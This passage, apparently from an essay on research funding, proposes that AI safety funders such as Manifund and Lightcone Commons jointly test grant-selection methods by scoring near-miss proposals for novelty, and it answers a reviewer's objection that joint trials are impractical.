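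Several funders could reach these numbers together. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, 89 by SFF and 234 by Manifund, an open platform for funding projects. Lightcone Commons would be a good place to start because it plans a round every three months and has imported applications from other funders. It also asks evaluators to rank more projects than they can afford, so it will have a record of many proposals that narrowly missed funding. Independent raters could score these for novelty, if the applicants agreed.

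Merle Jacob, who reviewed the paper by Stafford and colleagues, objects that joint trials are rarely practical because funders have different powers and rules, and suggests testing several schemes at one funder instead. Alignment funders may find it easier to cooperate, since some already share applications and split the cost of grants. They wouldn't need identical procedures, because each could compare its own winners with its own pool, as long as they all used the same novelty scale and agreed on it before seeing the results.
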